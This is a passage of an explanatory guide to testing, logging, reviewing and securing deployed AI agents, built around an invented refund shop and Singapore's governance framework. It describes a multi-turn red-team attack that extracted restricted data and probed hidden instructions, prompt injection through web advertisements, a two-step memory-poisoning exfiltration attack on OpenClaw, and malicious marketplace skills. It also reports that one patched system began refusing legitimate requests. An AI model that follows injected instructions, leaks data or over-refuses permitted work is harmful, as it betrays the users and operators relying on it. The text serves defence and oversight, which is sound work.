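| The agent sends more than 90 "returns period has ended" replies in a day (60 is normal) | Staff investigate the same day |
| The payment company reports a refund that the log does not contain | The gateway stops all refunds |
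| The log store receives nothing for 15 minutes during the day | The gateway stops all refunds |

The third rule would not have caught the kettle fault. The 26 wrong refusals came over about three weeks, and roughly one a day is too few to stand out from the usual 60. Software could have caught the first one by comparing the order date in each refusal with the policy version and alerting staff to any mismatch, but only if the shop had thought of that mistake in advance. IMDA also recommends regular audits, which give people a chance to find faults that no rule describes.

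Agents can also flood a log. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that an agent often retries after a refusal, whereas a person would read the error and stop. Their system therefore keeps one row for each type of action it does not recognise and updates that row on each attempt, instead of adding a new one. The row contains the names of the arguments but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

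### Full records and privacy

An audit log is good evidence because it is detailed, long-lived and hard to alter, but these qualities also make it a bad place for personal data, especially as its owner may have to show it to outsiders. If the shop deletes a customer's record, it breaks the chain of records, but if it blacks out the details before writing the record, nobody can later establish what the agent did.

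Oswal and Cadeddu's solution is to store a hash of the full arguments alongside a reduced version of them. Take an agent that sends an email:

1. Before anything leaves the agent's machine, software puts all the arguments in a standard order and calculates their SHA-256 hash.
2. It then sorts the fields into three groups. The number of attachments passes unchanged. The recipient's address passes only as a domain, such as "example.com", which is enough to check a rule against emailing outsiders. The subject and the body do not pass at all.
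3. The log stores the hash and the reduced fields.

An auditor who gets the original email from another source can recalculate the hash and confirm that it matches. Because the hash covers the original arguments, the company can later move a field to another group without invalidating old records. Of Oswal and Cadeddu's 19 fields, 11 passed unchanged, six passed in reduced form and two did not pass. Other companies' fields might divide differently.

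Reducing a field can still leave identifying information in the record. An early version of Oswal and Cadeddu's software replaced identifying numbers in file paths, but it let `patient-record-778812` through because the number was part of a longer name. The software now drops the last part of the path. The test that caught the leak searched the whole output for the identifying value, not just the field where it belonged.

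The hash is reliable only if the agent's machine calculates it from the arguments it actually used, which the server cannot check. An outsider who sees the hash can also test guesses at the arguments, using the same method an auditor uses to confirm a match. The arguments in the kettle record are one of a few templates and a five-digit order number, so a computer could try every combination in seconds. For data this predictable, the shop should include a secret key in the calculation.

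A hash also can't restore a lost original, so the shop still needs the details for as long as customers can dispute a decision. It can store them separately from the chain, which holds the hashes and version numbers, and delete them after a year unless the law requires otherwise. Deleting them leaves the chain intact. Tallam notes that if the shop later wants to delete old chain records, it must either keep enough of their hashes to check the rest or accept that it cannot verify anything before a certain date.

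After that year, staff could still show which returns policy the model received for the kettle ticket, but not what the customer wrote.

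## Reviewing, testing and reversing changes

In the invented shop's kettle dispute, the instructions and tools were correct, but a new harness matched August orders with the September returns policy. A reviewer who checked the instructions and tools one file at a time would have found nothing wrong. The shop therefore needs to review and test the instructions, tools and harness together, and to know which combination to restore when a change fails.

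### One record for each release

A configuration record lists the exact model, instructions, tools, permissions and runtime environment that make up one release of an agent. After repairing the harness, the shop approves this one:

| Part | Release 25 of the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, version of 4 August |
| Instructions | System prompt 31; returns policies 3 and 4; reply templates 9 |
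| Tools | `read_ticket` 3, `look_up_order` 7, `issue_refund` 5, `send_template_reply` 6 |
| Permissions | Permission rules 12; refund limits of $50 per order and $5,000 a day |
| Runtime environment | Container image 55; harness 2.9; proxy rules 8 |
| Approval | Head of customer service, 6 November; replaces release 24 |

Each number refers to a stored version with its own fingerprint. If the shop changes any of them, even by one word, the result is release 26. Log entries can include the release number, so staff can find every ticket a faulty release handled. The record identifies the agent's credentials but does not contain them, so investigators can read it safely and restoring an old release cannot restore an old password.

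The model provider runs Model X and the warehouse company runs `look_up_order`, so for these two entries the shop can store the model's version name and a fingerprint of the tool's definition, but not a working copy of either.

### Tracing a change through its dependencies

Quessadda-Vial (2026), who works at the consulting firm PwC, proposes a general form of this record in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*. ACM adapts established methods of software version control. Every agent, prompt, tool, model, policy or workflow is a separate item, and editing one creates a new version and leaves the old one unchanged. A baseline is a fixed set of exact versions, like release 25. ACM stores what happens during a run separately, so a run cannot alter the configuration it started from.

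ACM also records how items depend on one another and the type of each dependency. "Blocking" and "warning" dependencies pass on the effect of a change, while "informational" and "none" dependencies do not. A blocking dependency can also prevent the dependent item from being used until someone reassesses it. Every item has one of three states, in rising order: None, Local (someone changed this item) and Propagated (the item depends on something affected).

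Suppose the warehouse company changes the date that `look_up_order` returns, from the day the customer ordered to the day the parcel left the warehouse. The shop has recorded these dependencies:

- The policy selector, a part of the harness, uses the date to choose a returns policy.
- The permission rules use the order number and price.
- The staff handbook mentions the tool (informational only).
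- The system prompt includes whichever policy the selector chose.
- The refund agent uses the tool, the system prompt and the permission rules.
- The refund workflow, which includes the staff approval queue, uses the agent.

The algorithm keeps a list of items to check, starting with the changed item and everything that directly depends on it. If an item's state rises, the algorithm adds any of that item's dependents that are not already on the list.

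| Step | Item checked | Result | Still to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `look_up_order` | Stays Local | Selector, rules, handbook, agent |
| 2 | Policy selector | Rises to Propagated; adds the prompt | Rules, handbook, agent, prompt |
| 3 | Permission rules | Rises to Propagated; agent already listed | Handbook, agent, prompt |
| 4 | Staff handbook | Stays None | Agent, prompt |
| 5 | Refund agent | Rises to Propagated; adds the workflow | Prompt, workflow |
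| 6 | System prompt | Rises to Propagated; adds the agent again | Workflow, agent |
| 7 | Refund workflow | Rises to Propagated; has no dependents | Agent |
| 8 | Refund agent | Already Propagated, so nothing changes | Nothing |

The list is empty, so no further item needs review. It always empties eventually, even if items depend on each other in a circle, because a state can only rise, and at most twice.

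The shop now has six items to review, including the tool itself. A check of direct dependents alone would have missed the system prompt and the workflow. The review should find the fault in the policy selector, which would wrongly give the 14-day policy to a customer who ordered a kettle on 28 August and whose parcel left on 2 September. People have to find that fault, because the algorithm only identifies which items to review.

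The search also relies only on what the shop has recorded. If nobody had noted that the selector uses the date, the search would have skipped the item that was about to fail. If the warehouse company changed the date without rewording the tool's definition, the fingerprint would still match and the search would never start. The shop's daily requests for fictitious orders would catch such a change, as long as they check the dates.

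#### How ACM performed

Quessadda-Vial ran 27 scenarios on each of three systems for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Some scenarios deliberately contained faults, such as missing dependencies, for the software to report. All the scenarios produced the expected results on all three systems. But the model, the software and the scenarios came from the same study, so they could share a mistaken assumption.

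A further test measured how far changes spread in a configuration of 11 items. Small and medium changes affected two items, while a model update affected five. ACM reduced the number of elements left for a person to check by 61.5% to 84.6%, but Quessadda-Vial did not measure how long the checking took. In a separate configuration of 13 items, ACM found all nine affected items, while a check of direct dependents found six. That configuration was designed to contain indirect dependencies, and any search that followed every dependency would also have found all nine.

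The method has not yet been tested on a large company's configuration, with hundreds or thousands of items, or on one that uses MCP. For a small company, the useful parts are the fixed record and the list of dependencies, which it could keep in a spreadsheet.

### Which changes trigger a review

IMDA recommends deciding in advance what triggers a review, and distinguishes technical, environmental, performance and regulatory triggers. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

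| Trigger | Example | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The provider replaces the model | Full review, all tests and a trial release |
| Technical | `look_up_order` changes | Reviews every item the search marks |
| Environmental | The shop starts selling furniture | Reconsiders the $50 limit and the returns policy |
| Performance | Refunds rise although nobody changed the release | Looks for a supplier's change or a fraud |
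| Regulatory | A new law extends the returns period | Updates the policy, the templates and their dates |

The shop should rerun all its tests after a supplier updates its model. Such an update is easy to underestimate because none of the shop's own files change, but every instruction now goes to a different model, including the ones the shop worded to correct the old model's habits. The shop cannot know in advance which habits have changed.

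The shop should request a dated model version, if the provider offers one, instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. It should log which version answered and run the same test tickets every day, which may reveal an unannounced change. When the provider retires the August version, the shop should prepare a release in which only the model differs. If it rewrites the prompt at the same time, it won't know which change caused a new fault.

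### Whether prompt changes need less review

IMDA suggests matching the review to the risk. Material changes, such as a model update or more autonomy for the agent, may need a full governance review, and changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment. "Minor changes such as prompt refinements" may get a lighter review. IMDA cites no evidence for treating prompt refinements as minor.

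There is a reasonable case for not sending every prompt edit to a committee. Teams edit prompts often, and most edits are small. If each one needed committee approval, staff would leave known mistakes in place for weeks or save up their edits for one large release, which makes a fault harder to trace. Reviewers who see too many requests also tend to read them less carefully. Some edits make little difference: McMillan found no detectable effect from moving an instruction within a project file or making the file longer. Enforced limits also contain the damage from a bad edit, because no wording can make `issue_refund` pay more than $50 without staff approval.

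People can't reliably tell whether an edit is minor from its size. One added sentence stopped Codex CLI from rewriting working code to fit an outdated file, and Anthropic's harmless-looking line about shorter replies lowered the quality of Claude Code's work. Changing "refuse claims without a photo" to "ask for a photo where possible" alters only a few words, but it could affect hundreds of refunds a week. This fits IMDA's advice to repeat tests with small variations to see whether an agent's behaviour stays stable.

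The evidence therefore supports less paperwork for prompt changes, but not less testing. Testing also costs less than the paperwork. At the shop's limit of $0.20 per ticket, 500 test tickets cost at most $100, and they can run overnight. The shop could run them for every edit and choose any further checks based on what the edit changes. A spelling correction in a greeting needs one reviewer, while any change to when the agent pays, refuses or asks for help gets the same review and trial as a new model.

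### Testing that forbidden actions fail

Most tests check that an agent can do its job, but a boundary test attempts something the agent must not be able to do and passes only if the attempt fails. In their account of sandboxing Claude Code, Roy and Narang say the useful part was watching a real request fail at the network boundary. A settings page would have shown only what the administrator intended.

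The invented shop runs these before every release, using its test accounts:

| Forbidden action | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| Look up an order from another account | The gateway |
| Refund $51 without approval | The decision point, which sends it to staff |
| Refund the same order twice | The payment code |
| Announce a refund before paying it | The permission rules |
| Contact an address that is not on the list | The proxy |
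| Write a file outside the temporary folder | The container |

A test program should send these requests directly rather than through the model. If a tester asks the agent to refund $51 and the model declines, the limit hasn't been tested and could still be broken. For each forbidden request, the program should also send a permitted one, such as a refund of $49. If both fail, the payment service may be down.

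Planted data can expose data leaks through routes that nobody thought to test. In the Grok Build investigation, Cereblab put fake secrets in the code repository and then found them unredacted in the agent's outgoing traffic. The shop could similarly give a fictitious customer an unusual address and search all outgoing requests for it.

The model's own behaviour needs separate tests, repeated many times because the same input can produce different results. IMDA recommends testing whole workflows, including whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order with the right inputs. Even if the agent ignores a planted instruction in all 300 runs of a test, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%.

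#### Knovel's test of CDL's system

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, has an internal agent system that answers managers' questions about the business. CDL mainly worried that the system might give people data they had no right to see. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, tested this with seven user accounts across four data domains, such as property and finance, which gives 28 combinations of user and domain.

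Knovel logged in as users with restricted access and held long conversations that gradually moved towards forbidden subjects. For example, a user with access only to property data might end by asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those given to authorised users, because a leak is hard to recognise without knowing the true figure. It also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether the system would correct the errors.

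The system blocked direct attempts to get restricted data. It also refused an indirectly worded request in a new conversation, but answered the same request after several legitimate questions. The attack needed both the indirect wording and the earlier conversation, so testing single questions would have missed it. One likely weakness was that a supervising agent checked users' roles, so access control depended partly on a model. In contrast, the refund agent's harness attaches the account number itself, and no conversation can change it.

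Knovel's second round of tests confirmed that CDL had fixed the leak, but the system had also begun to refuse legitimate requests to explain its reasoning. A fix is a change, so it needs the full set of tests, including those the system passed before.

#### The Google and Singapore government trial

From August 2025, Google and three Singapore agencies spent about four months testing computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026), the agents tested government websites, checked the safety of chatbots and helped people apply for social assistance.

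For the website tests, the organisers planted faults in advance, including inactive pages, filler text and staging-site addresses, and the agent found them. Planting known faults is a good way to test an agent, since one that reports no faults may have overlooked them. In the chatbot tests, the agent entered prompts almost perfectly in different languages and formats, but it read the screen through screenshots and had trouble reproducing long answers accurately. If an agent misquotes a chatbot's answers, an unsafe chatbot could pass the test, so people still need to compare a sample of the quoted answers with the originals.

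The organisers also tested prompt injection through web pages, for example by putting instructions in advertisements. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that such instructions could convince an agent that its task required a malicious action. The social assistance agent occasionally went to other websites because it mistook ordinary text for an instruction. IMDA suggests a list of permitted websites, which would block these visits even when the agent misreads a page.

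Early in the trial, the model's default content filters interrupted the safety tests by blocking the harmful prompts the agent was supposed to send. Testers may have to switch such filters off, but then they are testing a different agent from the one the public will use. A test version therefore needs its own configuration record so reviewers can see what differed.

The published accounts describe these failures but not how often they occurred. They help in deciding what to test, but they do not show how safe computer-use agents are.

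### A trial release

Customers bring situations that nobody thought to test. IMDA therefore recommends introducing agents gradually by limiting the users, tools or systems involved, as GovTech did with its coding assistants. The invented shop can limit the number of tickets the agent handles.

Suppose release 26 contains a new paragraph about damaged goods. Under release 25, the agent pays automatic refunds on 20% of tickets, and the shop wants to know if the new release raises this to 26%. The shop randomly sends 100 of its 1,000 daily tickets to release 26 and the rest to release 25. How long should the trial run?

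The shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two releases pay equally often. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 26% if there is one. The usual formula gives the number of tickets for each release:

`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.74) ÷ (0.26 − 0.20)² ≈ 770`

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. At 100 trial tickets a day, 770 tickets take eight days. Because release 25 handles 900 tickets a day, about 460 trial tickets would be enough for the comparison, but running it for eight days also covers every day of the week. Smaller effects take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 23% would require about 2,900 tickets per release, which would take a month.

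With an average refund of $20, a rise to 26% would cost 6 × $20 = $120 a day during the trial. If the shop had released the new version to everyone, the agent would have tried to pay 260 × $20 = $5,200 a day and reached the $5,000 cap.

The shop should set the length of the trial before it starts. If staff check the figures every morning and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm will be far higher than 5%. They should still stop at once if the agent breaks a boundary, whatever the refund rate.

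A higher refund rate can also be an improvement if release 25 was refusing valid claims. To find out, staff have to read a sample of tickets from both releases. A trial this size can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one ticket in 1,000 has about a 45% chance of not appearing in 800 tickets, so the shop also needs a plan for failures after release.

### What to do in an emergency

Suppose release 26 passes its trial and goes to every customer. A week later, staff discover that the agent has paid 90 claims with photos copied from the internet, and they don't know whether an attacker has also stolen a credential. They should act in this order:

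1. **Stop all runs.** The gateway refuses every tool call, which also halts tickets already in progress. Staff freeze the refunds awaiting approval and keep the containers as evidence.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** The shop cancels every credential that the agent, the gateway or the proxy used.
3. **Restore the last good record.** The shop brings back release 25 with new credentials and runs the boundary tests before reopening it.
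4. **Repair completed actions.** Staff find every ticket that release 26 handled and correct the results.

Stopping the agent comes first because it may make another wrong payment at any minute. But a thief can still use a stolen credential from another computer, so the shop has to revoke the credentials immediately afterwards. Roy and Narang point out that every system which accepts an exposed credential may need to be investigated to establish what left the machine and whether anyone used the credential. If the shop restored the agent before revoking the old credentials, they would go back into use.

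While the agent is off, people have to do its work. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do a process by hand once agents have taken it over. The shop's staff can't handle 1,000 tickets a day, so they need a plan for which customers to help first.

The shop should restore the whole record, because parts from different releases may not fit together. If staff brought back an old prompt that tells the agent to enter refunds in dollars but kept a version of `issue_refund` that takes cents, a $42 refund would become 42 cents. The previous release may also be faulty. The kettle fault went unnoticed for weeks, and restoring any release from that time would have brought it back. An old release may also contain a security flaw that a later one fixed, or need a model that the provider has since retired. The shop should know before an emergency which old releases it can still run.

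#### Why restoring a version does not undo a payment

Restoring release 25 changes what the agent does with the next ticket, but it doesn't reverse the 90 payments. Those are entries in the accounts of the payment company and the customers' banks, which the shop's configuration files don't control. ACM's baselines can likewise reconstruct an old configuration, but not the state of the world before the agent acted.

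To recover the money, the shop has to take new actions, such as asking customers to repay it or disputing the claims. Some customers will refuse, and others may have had a valid claim despite the suspicious photo. At $20 each, the 90 refunds come to $1,800, and the shop may decide recovering them all would cost more. Wrong refusals are easier to correct because the shop can pay the refund, as it did for the kettle. An email can't be withdrawn, so staff have to send a correction.

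People should make these repairs through a separate, logged process. The agent has no tool for taking money back, and the rule of one refund per order would block a second payment to a customer who had received 42 cents instead of $42.

The shop can make some payments reversible by delaying them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore says that review after the event can be enough for lower-risk actions if the outcome is reversible and people have a way to seek redress. Automatic refunds currently can't be reversed. If the payment code held each one for 24 hours, staff who noticed a fault the same day could cancel the refunds before the shop sent any money. Honest customers would wait one day longer.

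## Singapore's framework and other official guidance

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* gives official advice on most of the work the invented shop has done, from choosing tools to reviewing changes. IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that want to deploy agents responsibly.

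Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists the framework among Singapore's non-binding guidelines. Ignoring it breaks no law, but other laws still apply to whatever an agent does. If the invented refund agent leaked customers' addresses, the shop could not defend itself against a data-protection claim by showing that it had read the framework.

### Version 1.5 and what followed

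IMDA published version 1.5 of the framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. This version added much of the advice that matters most for tools, instructions and runtime environments. It explains when to enforce a limit in software and when to rely on a prompt, recommends ways to review changes, and advises tracking how often and how fast reviewers reject an agent's actions. It also adds controls and logs to an agent's core components, alongside its model, instructions, memory and tools. The factors that make errors more likely now include complex systems and agents that an outside company provides. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers the new version clearer in practice, particularly for systems of several agents.

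Singapore has since added to the guidance around the framework. On 14 October IMDA announced a testing guide for agentic systems and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The government is also studying tighter protection for the riskiest uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that it is strengthening its frameworks to allow for more autonomous agents. Until the government finishes its review, the existing guidelines apply to agents, according to Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026). In November a minister told Parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards with industry,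 regulators and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). IMDA calls the framework a living document, so a company should look for a newer version before adopting this one.

### The four dimensions

IMDA divides its advice into four "dimensions" and expects organisations to return to the earlier ones when monitoring reveals a problem.

**Assess and bound the risks upfront.** An organisation first asks whether the task suits an agent, since ordinary software with fixed steps may do it better. It then limits the agent's tools, data and autonomy. Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract figures from documents such as tax filings and property records, then write and check the draft. They run only when a predefined workflow starts them, and they can't accept or reject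 a client. Staff check the work after the agents assess the documents and again at the end.

**Make humans meaningfully accountable.** IMDA wants each organisation to define who is responsible for what, both among its own teams and with its suppliers. PwC Singapore did this for an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. The use case owner is responsible for whether the system suits its purpose, and a technology risk team advises on access rights and data sources. The team that built the system maintains its prompts and tools and manages model updates. Users must check each draft before using it.

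**Implement technical controls and processes.** This covers most of what the invented shop has built, including access controls, tests, gradual release, monitoring and change review. It also covers checks on an agent's output. For example, Cyber Sierra's questionnaire system evaluates each answer with a second model and a set of automatic scores, and the agent revises it. If the answer still fails after three rounds, the software ends the run.

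**Enable end-user responsibility.** People who deal with an agent should know that it is an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which person to contact when it goes wrong. Workday, which sells HR and finance software, gives users of its recruiting agent a factsheet explaining that the agent can review candidates against a job's requirements but can't make hiring decisions. The refund shop could include a link for contacting a member of staff in every refusal. Most of the 26 customers in the kettle dispute never complained, and an easy way to object might have exposed the fault weeks earlier.

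IMDA also recommends training for employees who work with agents, because agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks that new staff usually learn from.

### What IMDA recommends and what it leaves open

| Subject | What IMDA recommends | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access | Give each agent only the tools and data its task needs; require strict input formats; avoid write access to sensitive databases | Which combinations of tools to forbid (Meta's Rule of Two is only in the reading list) |
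| Outside tools | Allow only trusted MCP servers; run their code in a sandbox; settle security and data duties by contract | What makes a server trustworthy, and how to notice that a tool has changed |
| Instructions | Give agents a set procedure where the task allows; use version control | Which texts to version, who approves an edit and whether to save the assembled input |
| Runtime environment | Run high-risk work, such as executing code, in a closed environment with limited network and data access | The kind of isolation, the permitted destinations and any spending limit |
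| Identity | Give each agent a unique identity that others can verify, with a person or department accountable for it; limit permissions in scope and time | Which identity system to use, and how to handle an agent that serves several people |
| Approval | Ask a person before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions; refuse if the approval system fails | The amounts that need approval, and how few rejections should cause concern |
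| Logging | Record actions and decisions, starting with the riskiest; make failures impossible to delete | The fields, the format, how long to keep records and what to leave out for privacy |
| Change review | Decide in advance what triggers a review; match the review to the risk | Which tests to run, and how to return to an earlier release |

Most of the advice in the left-hand column would suit a bank as well as a shop because the right-hand column is so long. A $50 approval limit makes sense for a shop selling kettles but not for a bank making corporate loans, so IMDA could hardly set one limit for everybody. Logging is different because investigators in any industry need to know which model, instructions and rules were in force when an agent acted. IMDA recommends version control and permanent logs, but it doesn't say that a log entry should identify the version. The shop could have followed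 both recommendations and still been unable to explain why its agent refused to refund the kettle.

### Applying the framework to OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can read files, run programs and remember earlier work, and users can extend it with skills that strangers publish. It began as a hobby project, appeared in November 2025 and spread quickly, but its security did not keep up. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them high in severity and more than 10 critical. The total is high partly because many people were looking for them. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from May, applies the framework to OpenClaw and draws on the experience of GovTech, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore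 (CSA) and companies that had tried the assistant, including Grab and Microsoft.

Suppose a manager at the invented shop installs OpenClaw on a work laptop and keeps the default settings. Staff can ask it in a Slack channel for a weekly report on complaints.

| Default | What could happen | IMDA's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can open any file the manager can, including stored keys and login tokens | Whoever takes over the agent can use the manager's accounts | Run it on a separate machine, under an account with few rights and with its own credentials |
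| It may accept instructions from anyone in the channel | A contractor asks for customers' addresses and gets them | Restrict who can post, or require approval outside the agent |
| It can install skills from a public marketplace | A skill contains malware | Use only skills with open code and a known publisher |
| It keeps its memory between sessions | A planted instruction survives a restart | Rebuild the agent from a clean copy and check its memory |
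| It writes its log to a temporary folder | Restarting the laptop erases the log | Send the log to permanent storage |

The security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as video downloaders or Google Workspace tools and installed software that steals data from Apple computers.

Memory allows a slower kind of attack, which IMDA illustrates with two instructions. The agent reads and remembers the first in a document, which tells it to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. Days later, it reads and remembers a second instruction, to copy any combined dataset to an external backup. When somebody next asks for a report, the agent collects the data and sends it to the attacker. Each instruction looks harmless by itself, so a reviewer who checked the documents separately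 could easily have passed both.

Restarting the agent would not help, because both instructions are in its memory. IMDA recommends routing all outgoing requests through a proxy that permits only approved services. This would stop the copy unless the attacker's "backup" was on an approved service. Requiring approval before data is sent outside the company would give the shop another chance to catch the copy. IMDA warns against relying on the prompt to trigger that approval, since the agent may "forget" it.

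The off switch, the network rules and the log must also be kept where the agent can't change them. Microsoft reached the same conclusion when it moved Azure SRE Agent's controls off the agent's machine. IMDA recommends using placeholders for credentials, much like the handles that Microsoft's proxy accepts.

Someone should run boundary tests on the agent before the manager lets staff use it. IMDA also suggests testing the approval step by asking the agent to "clean up the folder". The agent should stop, list what it would delete and wait for an answer. The tester should then refuse and check that nothing was deleted.

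This case study is more practical than the framework, which has no comparable advice on proxies, placeholder credentials or rebuilding an agent. It has two weaknesses. First, IMDA warns that both containers and virtual machines may fail to isolate OpenClaw well enough without further safeguards, but its reason, a shared kernel, applies only to containers. A reader might wrongly conclude that the two offer equal protection. Second, IMDA tells users to install updates promptly without explaining how to combine this with change review. OpenClaw had released more than 100 updates by 27 April, or more than one every two days. Few companies could test each one properly, and those that wait for a monthly test leave known flaws unpatched. A sensible compromise is to install security fixes after a short set of boundary tests and hold everything else for the full review.

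The remedies also remove much of OpenClaw's appeal. IMDA acknowledges that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, and asks users to accept the risk deliberately rather than by leaving default settings in place. The shop has no reason to accept that risk for a weekly complaints report, because a scheduled database query would produce the same figures with no memory, skills or chat channel to attack.

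Singapore's authorities repeated the warning to the public in November. They said of personal agents that "you cannot treat them like human assistants" or give them the same access and trust, according to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026).

### CSA's addendum and taint tracing

For security, IMDA refers readers to CSA's addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. The addendum is for owners of agentic systems. CSA's official page, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), is dated 17 June 2026 and describes the addendum as released for public consultation. CSA presents the practical measures in the guidelines' companion guide as options to consider.

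IMDA recommends the addendum for two methods. Threat modelling means writing out the steps an attacker might take, for example by poisoning an agent's memory or misusing a tool. Taint tracing means following untrusted data through the system to see what it can influence. For the refund agent, it works like this:

1. The customer writes the email, so the text that `read_ticket` returns is untrusted.
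2. The model reads that text, so everything the model then produces is untrusted too.
3. The model chooses the order number for `look_up_order`, the order and amount for `issue_refund`, and the template for `send_template_reply`. All of these are untrusted.
4. The harness attaches the account number from the customer's login. The email can't influence it, so it stays trusted.

Each untrusted value that reaches a sensitive function needs a check in ordinary code. The gateway compares the order number with the account, and the payment code limits the amount. The trace also includes the choice of template, which has no equivalent check. Software can confirm that the template exists, but not that "returns period has ended" is the right answer. An attacker gains little from a wrong refusal, so the shop can reasonably accept this risk. The risk would be harder to accept if one of the templates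 promised compensation.

### GovTech's capability framework

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a website from 2025, starts from what an agent can do. It separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that come with a particular capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a later version of the framework. It defines a capability as a type of action the agent can carry out by itself, such as running code, searching the internet or making business transactions.

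Singapore's framework uses capabilities rather than tools as its unit of analysis because tools are too numerous and change too fast. Several search products do the same job, while a single GitHub server lets an agent both read proposed changes and write code. If a company wrote separate rules for each tool, they would soon be out of date or contradict each other.

Every entry in their risk register combines a part of the system, a way it can fail and the resulting harm. The part can be a component such as the instructions, a design choice such as the access controls, or a capability. The failure can be the agent's own, an attacker's manipulation or a fault in a tool. For the refund agent, one entry might combine business transactions, manipulation and fraud, to cover a customer's email that tricks the agent into paying a false claim. The company then looks for controls that make this less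 likely or, like the shop's $50 cap, limit the damage.

Controls come in three levels. Organisations must adopt Level 0 controls exactly as written, and should adopt Level 1 controls or adapt them meaningfully. Khoo and colleagues recommend Level 2 controls for high-risk systems. Level 0 is mandatory only for organisations that choose the framework, and has no legal force by itself. Even so, it gives a company with hundreds of agents a minimum standard that every project team must meet, which IMDA's framework lacks.

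The approach can hide important differences between tools. `send_email` and `send_template_reply` would probably both count as "official communication", although an attacker could do far less with the second. A company should therefore use capabilities to find its riskiest agents and then examine the tools themselves. Khoo and colleagues also suggest registering only risks that research or industry cases support. This keeps the register short, but a company that applied the test strictly would omit new attacks until they had harmed somebody else.

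### Australia, the United States and the European Union

The Australian Government has an agentic AI addendum to its technical standard for AI, and agencies that use agents should follow both. Under statement AGT.7, agencies should select tools that let agents work beyond their own environment and list the protocols they need, such as MCP. This may involve measures similar to Singapore's: only necessary tools, clear permissions and execution limits, approved interfaces, and audit logs that cover both agents and tools. The addendum uses mild wording, such as "should" for the criterion and "may include" for the logs. It applies to government agencies, so private companies could use it but are not required to.

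In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance that is voluntary for private companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework dates from 2023, before agents were common. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers agents' security and identity, among other subjects. Shared identity standards would help with agents that act for several people, a problem IMDA leaves open.

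The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them to record events automatically. Both providers and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about public benefits. X0PA, one of the companies in IMDA's case studies, sells agents that help to screen job candidates, so these duties would probably cover its product in Europe. The duties probably don't apply to a shop's refund agent.

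The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. A company should check the current text of the Act before planning around either date.

| Guidance | Whom it addresses | Is it binding? | Main use for an agent's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Any organisation that deploys agents | No | An overview of the whole job |
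| CSA's addendum | Owners of agentic systems | No | Security controls and taint tracing |
| GovTech Singapore's framework | Organisations with many agents | Only by an organisation's own choice | Matching controls to capabilities |
| Australian Government's AGT.7 | Australian government agencies | Agencies "should" comply | A short list for tool access |
| NIST's work on agents | Companies and standards bodies | No | Future standards for security and identity |
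| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Yes, from the date in force | Minimum duties for logs |

Khoo and colleagues object that the AI Act and NIST's 2023 framework set out principles without examining specific technical measures. The Act is more specific than Singapore's framework about how long to keep logs, but for most high-risk uses it doesn't specify which fields to record either. A European recruiter could keep six months of logs and still be unable to tell which prompt led to a candidate's rejection.

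### How far the case studies support the advice

IMDA's preference for enforced limits is its best-supported recommendation. It is consistent with Uppala's experiments, in which models kept choosing forbidden tools until software removed those tools. IMDA accepts a model as the safeguard for risks that take too many forms for fixed rules, such as harmful content. It recommends adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

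The framework is less consistent in its examples. Its sample controls for planning are prompting the agent to check its own plan and to confirm what the user wants, and logging its reasoning. The two prompts are written limits. Ant International, a payments company, is testing a stronger method. Software turns a user's plain-language description of a task into a step-by-step procedure with limits. Once the user confirms the procedure, the software converts it into code that runs the same way each time. Compliance officers who aren't programmers can read the procedure, but someone still has to test that the code matches it.

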